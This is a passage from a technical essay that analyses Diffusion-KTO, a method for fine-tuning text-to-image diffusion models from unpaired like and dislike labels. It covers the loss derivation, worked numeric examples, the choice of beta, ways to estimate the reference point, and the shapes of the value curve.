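The three-line derivation is less rigorous than it looks, because D3PO's relation holds for the best model $\pi^*$, but the loss applies it to the model being trained. At the start of training, the log-ratio of every step is zero whether or not people liked the picture, so it doesn't estimate how good a step is. Training then raises or lowers the log-ratio depending on the label.

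The averages differ as well. The first line averages over steps that the model itself takes, and D3PO does this by generating fresh images in every round of training. Diffusion-KTO, like Diffusion-DPO, instead adds noise to finished images from a dataset. This takes much less work because no images have to be generated or judged during training. But the model is then trained on noisy versions of pictures it might rarely produce itself, and the training may never cover some of its typical mistakes.

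### From step probabilities to denoising errors

Li and colleagues' paper leaves the objective in terms of log-ratios. Getting from there to something a program can compute takes a little algebra, and the pseudocode for D3PO supplies the starting point. The Gaussian step has the same variance $\sigma_t^2$ under both models, and its centre is

$$\mu_\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

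Because the variances are equal, the normalising factors of the two Gaussians cancel and only squared distances remain:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)}=\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

This is exact for any particular $x_{t-1}$. In training, though, we have a finished image $x_0$, a noisy version $x_t$ and the noise $\epsilon$ that went into it. Given $x_0$ and $x_t$, the noising process makes $x_{t-1}$ a Gaussian too, and its centre has the same form as $\mu_\theta$ with the true noise $\epsilon$ in place of the estimate. If we average over $x_{t-1}$, the spread adds the same amount to both squared distances and drops out. The average log-ratio is

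$$\omega_t\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\Big),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

The bracket is $r_t$, the drop in denoising error from the Diffusion-DPO loss. If a constant replaces the weight $\omega_t$, as it usually does in Diffusion-DPO, we can fold that constant into $\beta$. The loss to minimise is then

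$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\Big[\sigma\big(w\,(\beta\,r_t-Q_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

Its gradient is easy to interpret. Write $m$ for the expression inside $\sigma$, and hold the reference point fixed, as KTO does:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\beta\,\sigma'(m)\,\nabla_\theta\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\Big]$$

The last factor is the gradient of ordinary denoising training. For a liked image, Diffusion-KTO therefore makes the same update as SFT, multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma'(m)$. For a disliked image, it makes the opposite update, which trains the network to predict the noise less accurately. The reference model affects only the size of the update, through the slope $\sigma'(m)$.

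Two averages are taken outside the curve $\sigma$, although a loss for whole images would take them inside. The first is the average over steps. The logarithm of a path's probability is a sum over its steps, so a whole-path version of KTO would add up the steps and then apply $\sigma$, whereas Diffusion-KTO applies $\sigma$ to one random step at a time. For a path with two steps, scaled rewards of 3 and −1, and a reference point of zero, averaging the rewards and then applying $\sigma$ gives $\sigma(1)=0.73$, while applying $\sigma$ to each reward and then averaging gives 0.61. With rewards of −3 and 1, averaging first gives the smaller value, 0.27 against 0.39. The second is the average over $x_{t-1}$, and moving it inside the curve, as the algebra above did, is inexact for the same reason.

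Diffusion-DPO makes a similar exchange, but $\log\sigma$ is concave everywhere, so Jensen's inequality gives a bound on its loss. Diffusion-KTO uses the logistic function, which is convex below its midpoint and concave above it, so Jensen's inequality gives no bound. Diffusion-KTO is more accurately described as a loss on individual steps than as an approximation to KTO on whole images.

### One training step

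A single update with the logistic curve goes as follows.

1. Draw a liked image with probability $\gamma$ and a disliked one otherwise, along with its prompt $c$. Set $w$ to +1 or −1.
2. Compress the image with the autoencoder to get $x_0$. Draw a step $t$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix them into $x_t$.
3. Run the trained network on $x_t$, $t$ and $c$, and compute its denoising error $e_\theta$.
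4. Run the reference network on the same input, without storing gradients, and compute $e_{\text{ref}}$.
5. Multiply the difference by $\beta$ to get the scaled reward, $\beta\,(e_{\text{ref}}-e_\theta)$.
6. Estimate $Q_{\text{ref}}$ from unrelated examples and treat it as a constant.
7. Compute $-\sigma\big(w\,(\beta\,(e_{\text{ref}}-e_\theta)-Q_{\text{ref}})\big)$, average it over the batch, and update the trained network.

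Each image requires two forward passes through a denoising network and one backward pass. If the examples for the reference point are not already in the batch, each one adds two more forward passes. The main computation per image is the same as in Diffusion-DPO.

D3PO requires far more computation. With its 20-step paths, generating two images takes 40 passes, and evaluating both models on every step of both paths takes another 80. That comes to 60 passes per image, though each image also supplies 20 training examples.

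### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 5{,}000$ and the denoising error on a liked image is 0.1502 for the reference model and 0.1500 for the trained model. The difference of 0.0002 gives a scaled reward of 1.0. If the reference point is 0.3, the margin $m$ is 0.7, the value $\sigma(0.7)$ is 0.668, and the slope is $0.668\times 0.332 = 0.222$. If a further update lowers the trained model's error to 0.1499, the scaled reward rises to 1.5 and the value to 0.769.

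If the same image is labeled "disliked", the margin changes sign and the value falls to 0.332. The slope is still 0.222 because the logistic curve is symmetric, so the update is the same size but in the opposite direction. The third row of the table shows a disliked image on which training has already raised the error.

| Label | Trained model's error | Reference model's error | Scaled reward | Margin $m$ | Value | Slope |
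|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 0.1500 | 0.1502 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.222 |
| Disliked | 0.1500 | 0.1502 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.332 | 0.222 |
| Disliked | 0.1504 | 0.1502 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 0.786 | 0.168 |

The falling slope matters most for disliked images. Denoising error can't fall below zero, but it can rise without limit, and a network that predicts noise badly enough produces no usable pictures. By the time the error on this disliked image has risen to about 0.1511, the margin is 5 and the slope is 0.007, about a thirtieth of what it was, so the image has almost no further influence. This protects the model only from the direct effect of that image, since updates for other images can still raise the error.

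### Why β is in the thousands

The example configuration for text in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, sets $\beta$ to 0.1. D3PO also sets it to 0.1, and its pseudocode uses the actual probabilities of the Gaussian steps. Most of the gap between these values and the 5,000 in Diffusion-KTO comes from a difference in units.

Stable Diffusion v1-5 compresses a 512-by-512 image to 16,384 numbers. The squared distance in the Gaussian formula is a sum over all of them, but the errors in the worked example are averages, so an average drop of 0.0002 is a total drop of about 3.3. Multiplying this by $\omega_t$ gives the log-ratio for one step. Halfway through Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, $\omega_t$ is about 0.0033 if the sampler adds back as much variance as the noising step put in, which makes the log-ratio about 0.011. If all 1,000 steps contributed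 the same amount, the log-ratio of the whole path would be about 11, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1 the scaled reward would be 1.1. In the worked example, the same drop in error gave a scaled reward of 1.0 with $\beta$ at 5,000.

The match is partly luck, because $\omega_t$ varies a good deal from step to step. Still, the calculation shows that a $\beta$ in the thousands makes up for averaging over the image, using one step instead of the whole path, and leaving out $\omega_t$. It does not hold the model thousands of times closer to the reference model than in text training.

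Li and colleagues' formula doesn't specify whether the error is a sum or an average over the 16,384 numbers, but only an average is consistent with the published setting of $\beta$. With a sum, the scaled reward in the example would be above 16,000, where the logistic curve is flat and training would stop. The formula also leaves unclear whether to include a factor of one half. Some versions of Diffusion-DPO put one in front of $\beta$, and the same factor here would make a setting of 5,000 behave like 2,500 in the loss above. Anyone comparing values of $\beta$ between two programs has to check for this factor first.

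### The published settings

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1-5 on four NVIDIA A6000 GPUs with two images per GPU. They trained for 10,000 iterations using the Adam optimizer, with $\beta$ set to 5,000 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ after 1,000 warm-up steps. They used the same settings for Stable Diffusion v2-1.

This is a short run. Eight images per iteration make 80,000 draws from a training set of about 928,000 images, so the model trained on less than 9 per cent of the data. Most of the images it trained on came up once, at a single noise level out of a possible 1,000. These figures assume that each iteration is one update on eight images. Li and colleagues don't mention gradient accumulation, a common technique that adds up gradients over several small batches before changing the weights. If they used it, the number of images could be several times higher.

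$\beta$ was chosen by trying values between 2,000 and 5,000 and comparing the average PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts. The score rose with $\beta$, though by less and less, and was highest at around 5,000. Since that is the top of the range, a larger value might have scored higher still.

In this loss, a larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner. With the reference point at zero, an image reaches a margin of 4, where the slope is only 0.018, after a change in error of 0.0008 at $\beta = 5{,}000$ and 0.0020 at $\beta = 2{,}000$. At the higher setting, each image therefore has little further effect on training while the model is still closer to the reference model. How far the weights move also depends on the learning rate. Hugging Face warns users of the text version that each value of $\beta$ has a maximum learning rate beyond which results get worse. Li and colleagues report no matching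 sweep of learning rates, so $\beta = 5{,}000$ may have done better partly because it suited the learning rate of $10^{-7}$.

The weights that Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues released as *Diffusion-KTO* (2024) replace the denoising network of Stable Diffusion v1-5 and leave its text encoder and autoencoder unchanged. Their sample code generates a picture in 50 steps with a guidance scale of 7. Guidance means running the network with and without the prompt at every step and exaggerating the difference between the two estimates, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. The loss doesn't include guidance, so the steps whose probabilities training adjusts differ slightly from the steps that produce the final pictures. Models trained with Diffusion-DPO or SFT have the same mismatch when sampled with guidance.

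### Models that predict a velocity

Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. In the usual version, $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, and the mixture is a straight line between the two:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-x_0$$

The network $v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ learns to estimate $v$. Diffusion-KTO needs little change to fit this case. The trained and reference networks each produce a velocity, and the difference between their squared errors replaces the difference in denoising error:

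$$r_t^{\,v}=\|v-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

The label, the reference point and the value function stay the same.

The loss is harder to interpret as a log-ratio for flow models because a standard flow-matching sampler adds no fresh noise. Each step has only one possible outcome, so there are no probability densities to compare. *VGGRPO* also applies the step-as-action view to flow models, but only when each step is Gaussian, which requires a sampler that adds noise. The mean of such a step is a linear function of the velocity, so the earlier algebra still holds with a different weight in place of $\omega_t$. Training never runs the sampler, so the program can compute the loss whether or not the sampler adds noise.

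The value of $\beta$ does not carry over. Rearranging the two definitions gives $\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v$, so an error in the velocity corresponds to a smaller error in the noise:

$$\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\|^2=(1-t)^2\,\|v-\hat v\|^2$$

Halfway along the path, the squared velocity error is four times the squared noise error. The drop of 0.0002 from the worked example becomes 0.0008, and the scaled reward at $\beta = 5{,}000$ becomes 4.0. With the reference point still at 0.3, the slope falls from 0.222 to 0.024. At $t=0.9$ the factor is 100 and the slope is nearly zero, so very noisy images would soon stop contributing to training. Multiplying $r_t^{\,v}$ by $(1-t)^2$ restores the original loss exactly. Alternatively, one can keep the plain velocity errors and look for a smaller $\beta$, which gives noisy steps more weight relative to clean ones than in the noise-prediction version.

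## Estimating the reference point

Training holds the reference point constant, so it affects an update only through the slope $\sigma'(m)$, by setting where each image sits on the value curve. The slope is largest when an image's scaled reward equals $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and falls to half its maximum when the two differ by 1.76. At $\beta = 5{,}000$, that gap corresponds to a difference in denoising error of only 0.00035, so a modest mistake in the reference point can change which images influence an update.

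A higher reference point favours liked images. If a liked image has a scaled reward of 2 and a disliked one has −2, both have a slope of 0.105 when $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is 0. When $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is 1, the liked image's slope rises to 0.197 and the disliked image's falls to 0.045. Ethayarajh and colleagues note the same asymmetry in KTO, where the reference point is a KL divergence and therefore never negative, so disliked examples reach the flat part of the curve sooner.

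### How KTO estimates it

Computing $z_0$ from the trained model's own output, as its definition requires, would mean generating new texts at every update, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the texts in the microbatch, the small group of examples that the program processes together. It shifts the texts by one place, so that the first prompt gets the second text, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

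$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j|c_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|c_i)}\right),\qquad j=(i \bmod m)+1$$

All examples in a microbatch share one reference point. If three prompts ask about tax, soup and football, the program shifts the answers by one, so it scores the soup recipe as an answer to the tax question, the football answer as a reply to the soup question, and the tax advice as a reply to the football question. If the log-ratios for these pairs are −4, 1 and −3, their average is −2, which is raised to zero to give the reference point. The microbatch must hold at least two examples, because shifting a single answer pairs it with its own prompt again.

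Each part of this shortcut introduces a bias. The KL divergence is an average over texts from the trained model, but the shortcut uses texts from the dataset, which can change even the sign of the estimate. Suppose the reference model generates two texts equally often and the trained model generates the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. Their average is 0.19 over the trained model's output, which is the correct KL divergence, but −0.22 over the reference model's output.

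Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched pairs, despite the extra forward pass, because people often choose the text that belongs to a prompt as a clear example of a good or bad answer. Its log-ratio therefore tends to be unusually high or low. Mismatched texts avoid that problem, but training may make a disliked text less probable after any prompt, and the average over mismatched pairs is then too low.

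Clamping the estimate at zero, by contrast, raises its average over many batches, because the clamp changes only negative estimates. The true value can't be negative, so each of these changes brings the estimate closer to the truth. Clamping also makes the estimate vary less.

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the biased estimate by arguing that a person's reference point would be biased too. People don't see the full range of texts a model could write, and they would give too much weight to outputs they had recently judged, whether or not those outputs suited the prompt, a bias known as the availability heuristic. This is a reasonable argument against requiring an unbiased estimate, but it is weak support for this one. The heuristic doesn't imply that people's errors resemble the log-ratio of an output paired with an unrelated prompt, or that their reference point can't fall below zero.

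*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends setting $z_0$ to zero when the reference model has already been through SFT on the same liked examples. The estimate would quickly approach zero in that case, so skipping it saves computation. If there was no SFT, or it used other data, the paper considers the estimate necessary. This second case includes Diffusion-KTO, because it starts from plain Stable Diffusion.

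### The version for denoising steps

Li and colleagues define the reference point as $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' denoising steps. To estimate it, they follow KTO and take

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'|s')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'|s')}\right)$$

over a batch of "unrelated pairs" of a state $s'$ and an action $a'$. The definition contains $\beta$, but the printed estimator does not. The likeliest explanation is that the formula came over from KTO unchanged. In the original loss, $\beta$ multiplies the difference $h_\theta-z_0$, so the estimate of $z_0$ doesn't need a $\beta$ of its own. In Diffusion-KTO, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ stands outside that multiplication and does need one.

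If denoising error drops by an average of 0.00006 on the unrelated examples, the reference point is 0.3 with the factor of 5,000 and 0.00006 without it. A program that followed the printed formula literally would effectively have no reference point. A reimplementation should multiply the average by the same factor that multiplies the image's own reward.

The word "unrelated" is also ambiguous. Since a state includes the prompt as well as the noisy image, there are at least three ways to form such a pair:

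- The program could take other images along with their own prompts. The pairs would be unrelated only to the image in training.
- It could give each noisy image another image's prompt, which is the closest match to KTO.
- It could combine a noisy image with the next step of a different image. This would be nearly useless, because the wrong next step lies so far from both models' predictions that small differences between them would produce huge log-ratios of either sign.

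The first two estimates are probably similar for images, although they would not be for text. Most of the information about the noise is in the noisy image, except at the noisiest steps, so a wrong prompt changes the denoising error much less than it changes the probability of a sentence. Swapping prompts therefore does less to remove the unusually large rewards of clearly good and clearly bad images.

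### Two images per GPU

Li and colleagues trained with two images on each of four GPUs. If the program estimates the reference point separately on each GPU, as KTO does for each microbatch, each estimate averages over only two examples.

Suppose the denoising error drops by 0.0004 and 0.0002 on the two examples on one GPU. With $\beta$ at 5,000, the scaled rewards are 2.0 and 1.0, and the reference point is their average, 1.5. On a second GPU, the error drops by 0.0002 on one example and rises by 0.0006 on the other. The scaled rewards are 1.0 and −3.0, which average −1.0, so the clamp sets the reference point to 0. A liked image with a scaled reward of 3.0 would get a slope of 0.149 on the first GPU and 0.045 on the second. For a disliked image at −2.0, the slopes would be 0.028 and 0.105. The GPU an image is assigned to can therefore change its influence by a factor of more than three.

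To see how often this might happen, suppose the scaled rewards of unrelated examples are normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. These figures are illustrative, since Li and colleagues don't report the spread.

| Examples in the average | Share of estimates that the clamp sets to zero | Mean reference point after the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 0.59 |
| 8 | 29% | 0.39 |
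| 32 | 13% | 0.32 |

With two examples, the reference point is off in about two batches out of five, and its mean is still nearly twice the correct value. Pooling the eight images across all four GPUs removes most of the upward bias. The real spread also depends on which denoising steps are in the batch, because per-step rewards differ in size. A reference point estimated from two very noisy images may be a poor guide for an almost clean one.

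### An exact formula for the KL divergence

The next calculation is not in Li and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their definition. Both models' steps are Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma_t^2$, so if we average the log-ratio over draws from the trained model, the spread cancels as it did for the reward:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big]=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}=\omega_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

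The weight $\omega_t$ also appeared in the reward, so folding it into $\beta$ as before gives $Q_{\text{ref}}=\beta\,\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. The program has already computed both noise predictions, so this estimate needs no unrelated examples or further forward passes. It also needs no clamp, because a squared difference can't be negative.

Averaging over the model's own steps from the same noisy image is also closer to the theory. For the best model, subtracting this average removes the constant $\beta\log Z$ exactly, as subtracting the KL divergence does for whole texts, but a reference point from other images can't remove it.

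But the exact value would change how the loss behaves. Substituting it into the margin and expanding the squares gives

$$m=2\,w\,\beta\,\big\langle\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}},\ \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, scaled in the same way as the squared errors. The first vector is how far training has moved the prediction, and the second is how far it still is from the true noise. In a one-number example with $\beta = 1$, let the true noise be 1 and the reference model's prediction 0.

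| Trained model's prediction | Drop in squared error | KL reference point | Drop minus reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.25 | −1.5 |

If the image is liked, a perfect prediction counts as neither a gain nor a loss. This is because a model that predicts the noise perfectly already takes the steps that lead to this image, so the image is no better than the model's own average. The curve is steepest at that point, so it no longer reduces the influence of liked images that the model has learned well.

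The exact reference point could also grow large. Training changes the predictions in many ways that neither help nor hurt on a particular image, and all of these changes add to the squared difference. In the earlier worked example, with a scaled reward of 1.0, a mean squared difference of 0.0005 between the predictions would raise the reference point from 0.3 to 2.5 and lower the slope for the liked image from 0.222 to 0.149. A disliked image with a scaled reward of −1.0 and the same reference point would have a slope of only 0.028, so disliked images would soon have almost no effect on training.

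That might help, because pushing disliked images too far damages the model, but it might also waste half the feedback. Averaging the exact value over the whole batch would be a compromise. The average would no longer cancel the constant for each image, but it would vary less between images than the individual values do.

### Training without a reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated their Zephyr experiment without $z_0$. The score on the hard reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), fell from 52.6 to 49.0, and the GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 49.5. Scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (58.6 to 58.5), and on the programming test HumanEval (30.9 to 30.7).

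The GSM8K evidence is weaker than it appears. All the scores in that comparison are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. If so, the drop is eight problems, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even without a reference point, KTO scored well above DPO's 40.0, so estimating the reference point explains only part of KTO's advantage over DPO in this experiment.

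Diffusion-KTO has no comparable test. Li and colleagues varied how they labelled images, how often they sampled liked ones, $\beta$ and the value function, but not $Q_{\text{ref}}$, so their results can't show whether the reference point improves the generated images.

The nearest test comes from diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in the words over several steps. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. As with images, nobody can compute the probability of a finished output exactly. The paper's method, ELBO-KTO, replaces each log-probability with a lower bound, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and estimates it from four or eight random maskings of the text. It uses the same maskings for the trained and reference models, so much of the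 random error cancels.

ELBO-KTO sets the reference point to the mean log-ratio of the examples in the batch, each with its own prompt. It needs no mismatched pairs, clamp or extra forward passes, and it still treats the mean as a constant in the gradient. Jindal and colleagues used batches of eight and compared training with this mean to training without a reference point in three settings. The figures are win rates against the original model. An automatic judge saw the answers in both orders, and ties counted as half a win.

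| $\beta$ | Learning rate | No reference point | Batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.4% | 64.7% |

The gains of 5 to 9 points are well above the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, which is about 2 points either way for the 65.9 figure. They are stronger evidence for a reference point than KTO's own ablation, and they come from a loss that also relies on random noise levels and an approximate log-ratio. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback-Binary, ELBO-KTO with the batch mean won 62.3 per cent of comparisons. But Jindal and colleagues never compared the batch mean with mismatched pairs, so their results don't show which estimate is better.

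They also prove that, among reference points shared by a whole batch, the batch mean minimises the random error in the centred rewards. Adding any fixed number to the mean preserves this property, so the proof supports using the batch mean to cancel random error but doesn't show whether the reference point should be at the mean, above it or below it.

With only two images in a batch, using the batch mean as the reference point would make the loss depend only on the difference between their scaled rewards. If a liked image has scaled reward $u_1$ and a disliked one has $u_2$, subtracting their mean gives both the same margin, $(u_1-u_2)/2$. Diffusion-DPO also uses only a difference, but here the images belong to different prompts and the constants don't cancel. A batch of eight largely avoids this problem, because each image contributes only an eighth of its own reference point.

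### A running average without a clamp

A program can also smooth the estimate over time. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats the implicit reward $r$ (including $\beta$) as the score of a classifier that separates liked texts from disliked ones. The loss, BCO, is $-\log\sigma(r-\delta)$ for a liked text and $-\log\sigma(\delta-r)$ for a disliked one, where the shift $\delta$ serves as the reference point.

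Their choice of $\delta$ comes from a comparison with DPO. For a liked text with reward $r^w$ and a disliked one with reward $r^l$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-(r^w-r^l)})$. Adding up the two BCO losses gives

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-(r^w-r^l)}+e^{-(r^w-\delta)}+e^{\,r^l-\delta}\Big)$$

The last two terms are positive, so the sum is larger than the DPO loss whatever the shift. Together they are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the rewards. If the rewards are 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13, and the BCO sum is 1.36 with no shift and 0.63 with a shift of 2. Without pairs, BCO sets $\delta$ to an exponential moving average, across batches, of the midpoint between the average liked reward and the average disliked reward.

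Smoothing would help most when batches are tiny. In the earlier example, the average of two scaled rewards had a standard deviation of 1.06. If each update keeps 90 per cent of the old value and takes 10 per cent from the new batch, the standard deviation falls to 0.24, about the same as averaging 38 images at once, but the estimate lags by several updates. The midpoint also doesn't depend on the mix of labels. If liked images average 2 and disliked ones −2, it stays at 0 however many of each the batch contains, while the plain mean of a batch with 80 per cent liked images would be 1.2.

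Jung and colleagues trained four models from the Llama and Qwen families on two paired datasets. The classifier loss did worse than DPO without the shift and about as well with it. An earlier version of the paper measured a smaller effect: adding only the shift raised a 1.6-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 12.2 to 13.8 per cent. BCO also beat KTO on the paired datasets, but the two differ in both curve and reference point, so we can't isolate the effect of the reference point estimate from that comparison.

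They argue that KTO's clamp obstructs training because the loss holds the average implicit reward near the reference point, while that average has to fall below zero as the model moves away from the reference model. The claim about the loss is doubtful, because the reference point sets the size of each update rather than a target for the average. The claim that the average has to fall below zero is exact only for texts drawn from the reference model, as in the two-text example above.

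The clamp also has a simpler problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that if the learning rate is too high, the rewards of liked and disliked examples both decline. Suppose they have fallen to −2 and −4, respectively. If the clamp holds the reference point at zero, the slopes are 0.105 and 0.018, so the disliked examples have almost no effect on training. With an unclamped reference point of −3, both slopes are 0.197 and the model keeps learning to separate the two groups.

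For images, however, a falling reward means a rising denoising error. An unclamped reference point would fall with the average reward, so training would keep raising the error on disliked images. This would remove much of the protection that the flat end of the curve provides. Threshold-Guided Optimization avoids this trade-off by moving the comparison from the loss to the labels.

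## The shape of the value function

An image's influence on training depends on both the reference point and the shape of the value curve. Li and colleagues compared three curves because they were unsure how much of prospect theory, beyond the reference point, would apply to images.

### Three curves and their slopes

As before, $m$ is the margin $w\,(\beta r_t-Q_{\text{ref}})$. It is positive when the model already fits the label, making a liked image more probable than the reference point requires or a disliked image less probable, and negative when the model conflicts with the label.

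| Value function | Shape | Slope | At $m=-4$ | At $m=0$ | At $m=+4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\sigma(m)$ | Concave | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| $-\log\sigma(-m)$ | Convex | $\sigma(m)$ | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| $\sigma(m)$ | S-shaped | $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |

With the concave curve, the model learns most from images it gets wrong and almost stops learning from those it gets right. DPO uses the same curve, so Li and colleagues describe this version as a variant of Diffusion-DPO that needs no pairs. The convex curve does the reverse. An exponential is the more typical convex choice, but it grows too fast at positive margins to train with.

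The slope of the logistic curve is the product of the other two slopes, so it is small whenever either of them is. The model therefore learns mainly from images near the reference point and little from very easy or very hard ones. The logistic slope peaks at 0.25, while the other two slopes approach 1 at extreme margins. But a difference in overall scale matters little, because the Adam optimizer largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient.

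### Wrong labels and hard images

Ethayarajh and colleagues state this property of the logistic curve as Proposition 4.1. For a text $y$, let $z=h_\theta(c,y)-z_0$. Its contribution to the gradient of the KTO loss is

$$\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|c)$$

with a minus sign for a liked text and a plus sign for a disliked one. As $z$ goes to plus or minus infinity, the contribution goes to zero, provided that the size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|c)$ stays bounded. Without that condition, the last factor could grow faster than the slope shrinks.

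Diffusion models do not automatically meet this condition. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it can grow without limit as training makes the model worse at denoising a disliked image. But the slope of the value function falls exponentially with the squared error, so the product of slope and gradient still goes to zero unless the network's output becomes extremely sensitive to its weights.

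Ignoring extreme examples helps when labels are wrong. Suppose a user likes an image but presses "dislike" by mistake. Training on similar liked images raises its scaled reward to 4, and because the image is labeled as disliked, its margin is −4. At that margin, the concave curve has a slope of 0.982, nearly twice its slope at the reference point. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.018, about a fourteenth of its slope at the reference point.

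If a batch has 90 correctly labelled images with a margin of +2 and 10 mislabelled ones with a margin of −2, and their gradients are otherwise equal in size, the mislabelled images supply 45 per cent of the total weight under the concave curve, 10 per cent under the logistic curve and 1.5 per cent under the convex curve. So the logistic curve stops mislabelled images from gaining extra influence, but it doesn't reduce their influence below their share of the data. If wrong labels were the only concern, the convex curve would be the best of the three.

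With the convex curve, the problem is instead that training on an image never tapers off. For a disliked image with a margin of 5, where the logistic curve is almost flat, the convex curve has a slope of 0.993. Training would keep raising the denoising error on that image at nearly full strength, and nothing in the loss would stop it before it damaged other images too.

The logistic curve also gives almost no weight to hard examples with correct labels. Suppose a user likes a watercolour in a style that is rare in the training data, and updates on thousands of other images have made the model worse at denoising it. Its margin may also be −4, and the loss would then treat it the same as the mislabelled image. In the published Diffusion-KTO run, most of the images used appeared only once, so an image whose margin was already this low when it appeared would have had almost no effect.

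Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can underfit complicated preferences for this reason, and they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. Halving $\beta$ changes a margin of −4 to −2 and raises the slope from 0.018 to 0.105. It also raises the slope for mislabelled images, so the right setting depends on how many of the hard examples have correct labels.

### Risk aversion and loss aversion

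Li and colleagues call the concave curve "loss-averse" and define a loss-averse function as any concave one. In prospect theory, concavity represents risk aversion, which is a preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same average. Loss aversion means the curve is steeper for losses than for gains, whatever its curvature. The 1992 power curve is loss-averse even though it is convex for losses. The Diffusion-KTO paper switches to "risk-averse" for the concave curve when it describes a later experiment.

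The two properties are easy to confuse because a loss also counts more than an equal gain on a strictly concave curve. On such a curve, however, the ratio depends on the amount at stake. With $\log\sigma$, a loss of 0.1 counts 1.05 times as much as an equal gain, and a loss of 4 counts 4.9 times as much. In the 1992 curve, the ratio is 2.25 for every amount.

A loss-averse version of the logistic curve would keep the S shape and multiply everything below the reference point by a factor such as 2.25. None of the three curves does this, so the experiments below don't test whether loss aversion helps.

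### A two-dimensional experiment

Li and colleagues first compared the curves on points in a plane, where the whole distribution a model has learned is visible. They pretrained small diffusion models on points from a Gaussian centred at (0.5, 0.8) with a variance of 0.04. They then fine-tuned the models on liked points from a Gaussian centred at (0.3, 0.8) and disliked points from one centred at (0.3, 0.6), both with a variance of 0.01. Finally, they plotted 3,500 points drawn from the trained model.

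The model trained with the concave curve avoided the disliked points so strongly that it also missed the liked distribution. The model trained with the convex curve behaved much like one trained with SFT. Its points tended to fall in the liked region, but some fell among the disliked ones. The logistic curve gave the best balance between matching the liked distribution and avoiding the disliked points.

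The slopes of the curves may explain this result. The centres of the two fine-tuning distributions are only two standard deviations apart, so a model that matched the liked distribution perfectly would assign 47 per cent more probability density to the centre of the disliked distribution than the pretrained model does. Learning the liked points therefore gives many disliked points a negative margin. The concave curve is steepest at those points, so training pushes hardest against them. The convex curve is nearly flat there, so training continues mostly on the liked points, which amounts to SFT.

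The experiment illustrates the slopes well but is weak evidence about images. It covers one arrangement of three Gaussians, and its results are judged from plots, with no measurement of how far each model ended up from the liked distribution. All the labels were correct, so the experiment does not test the argument about mislabelled data.

### Ablations on images and text

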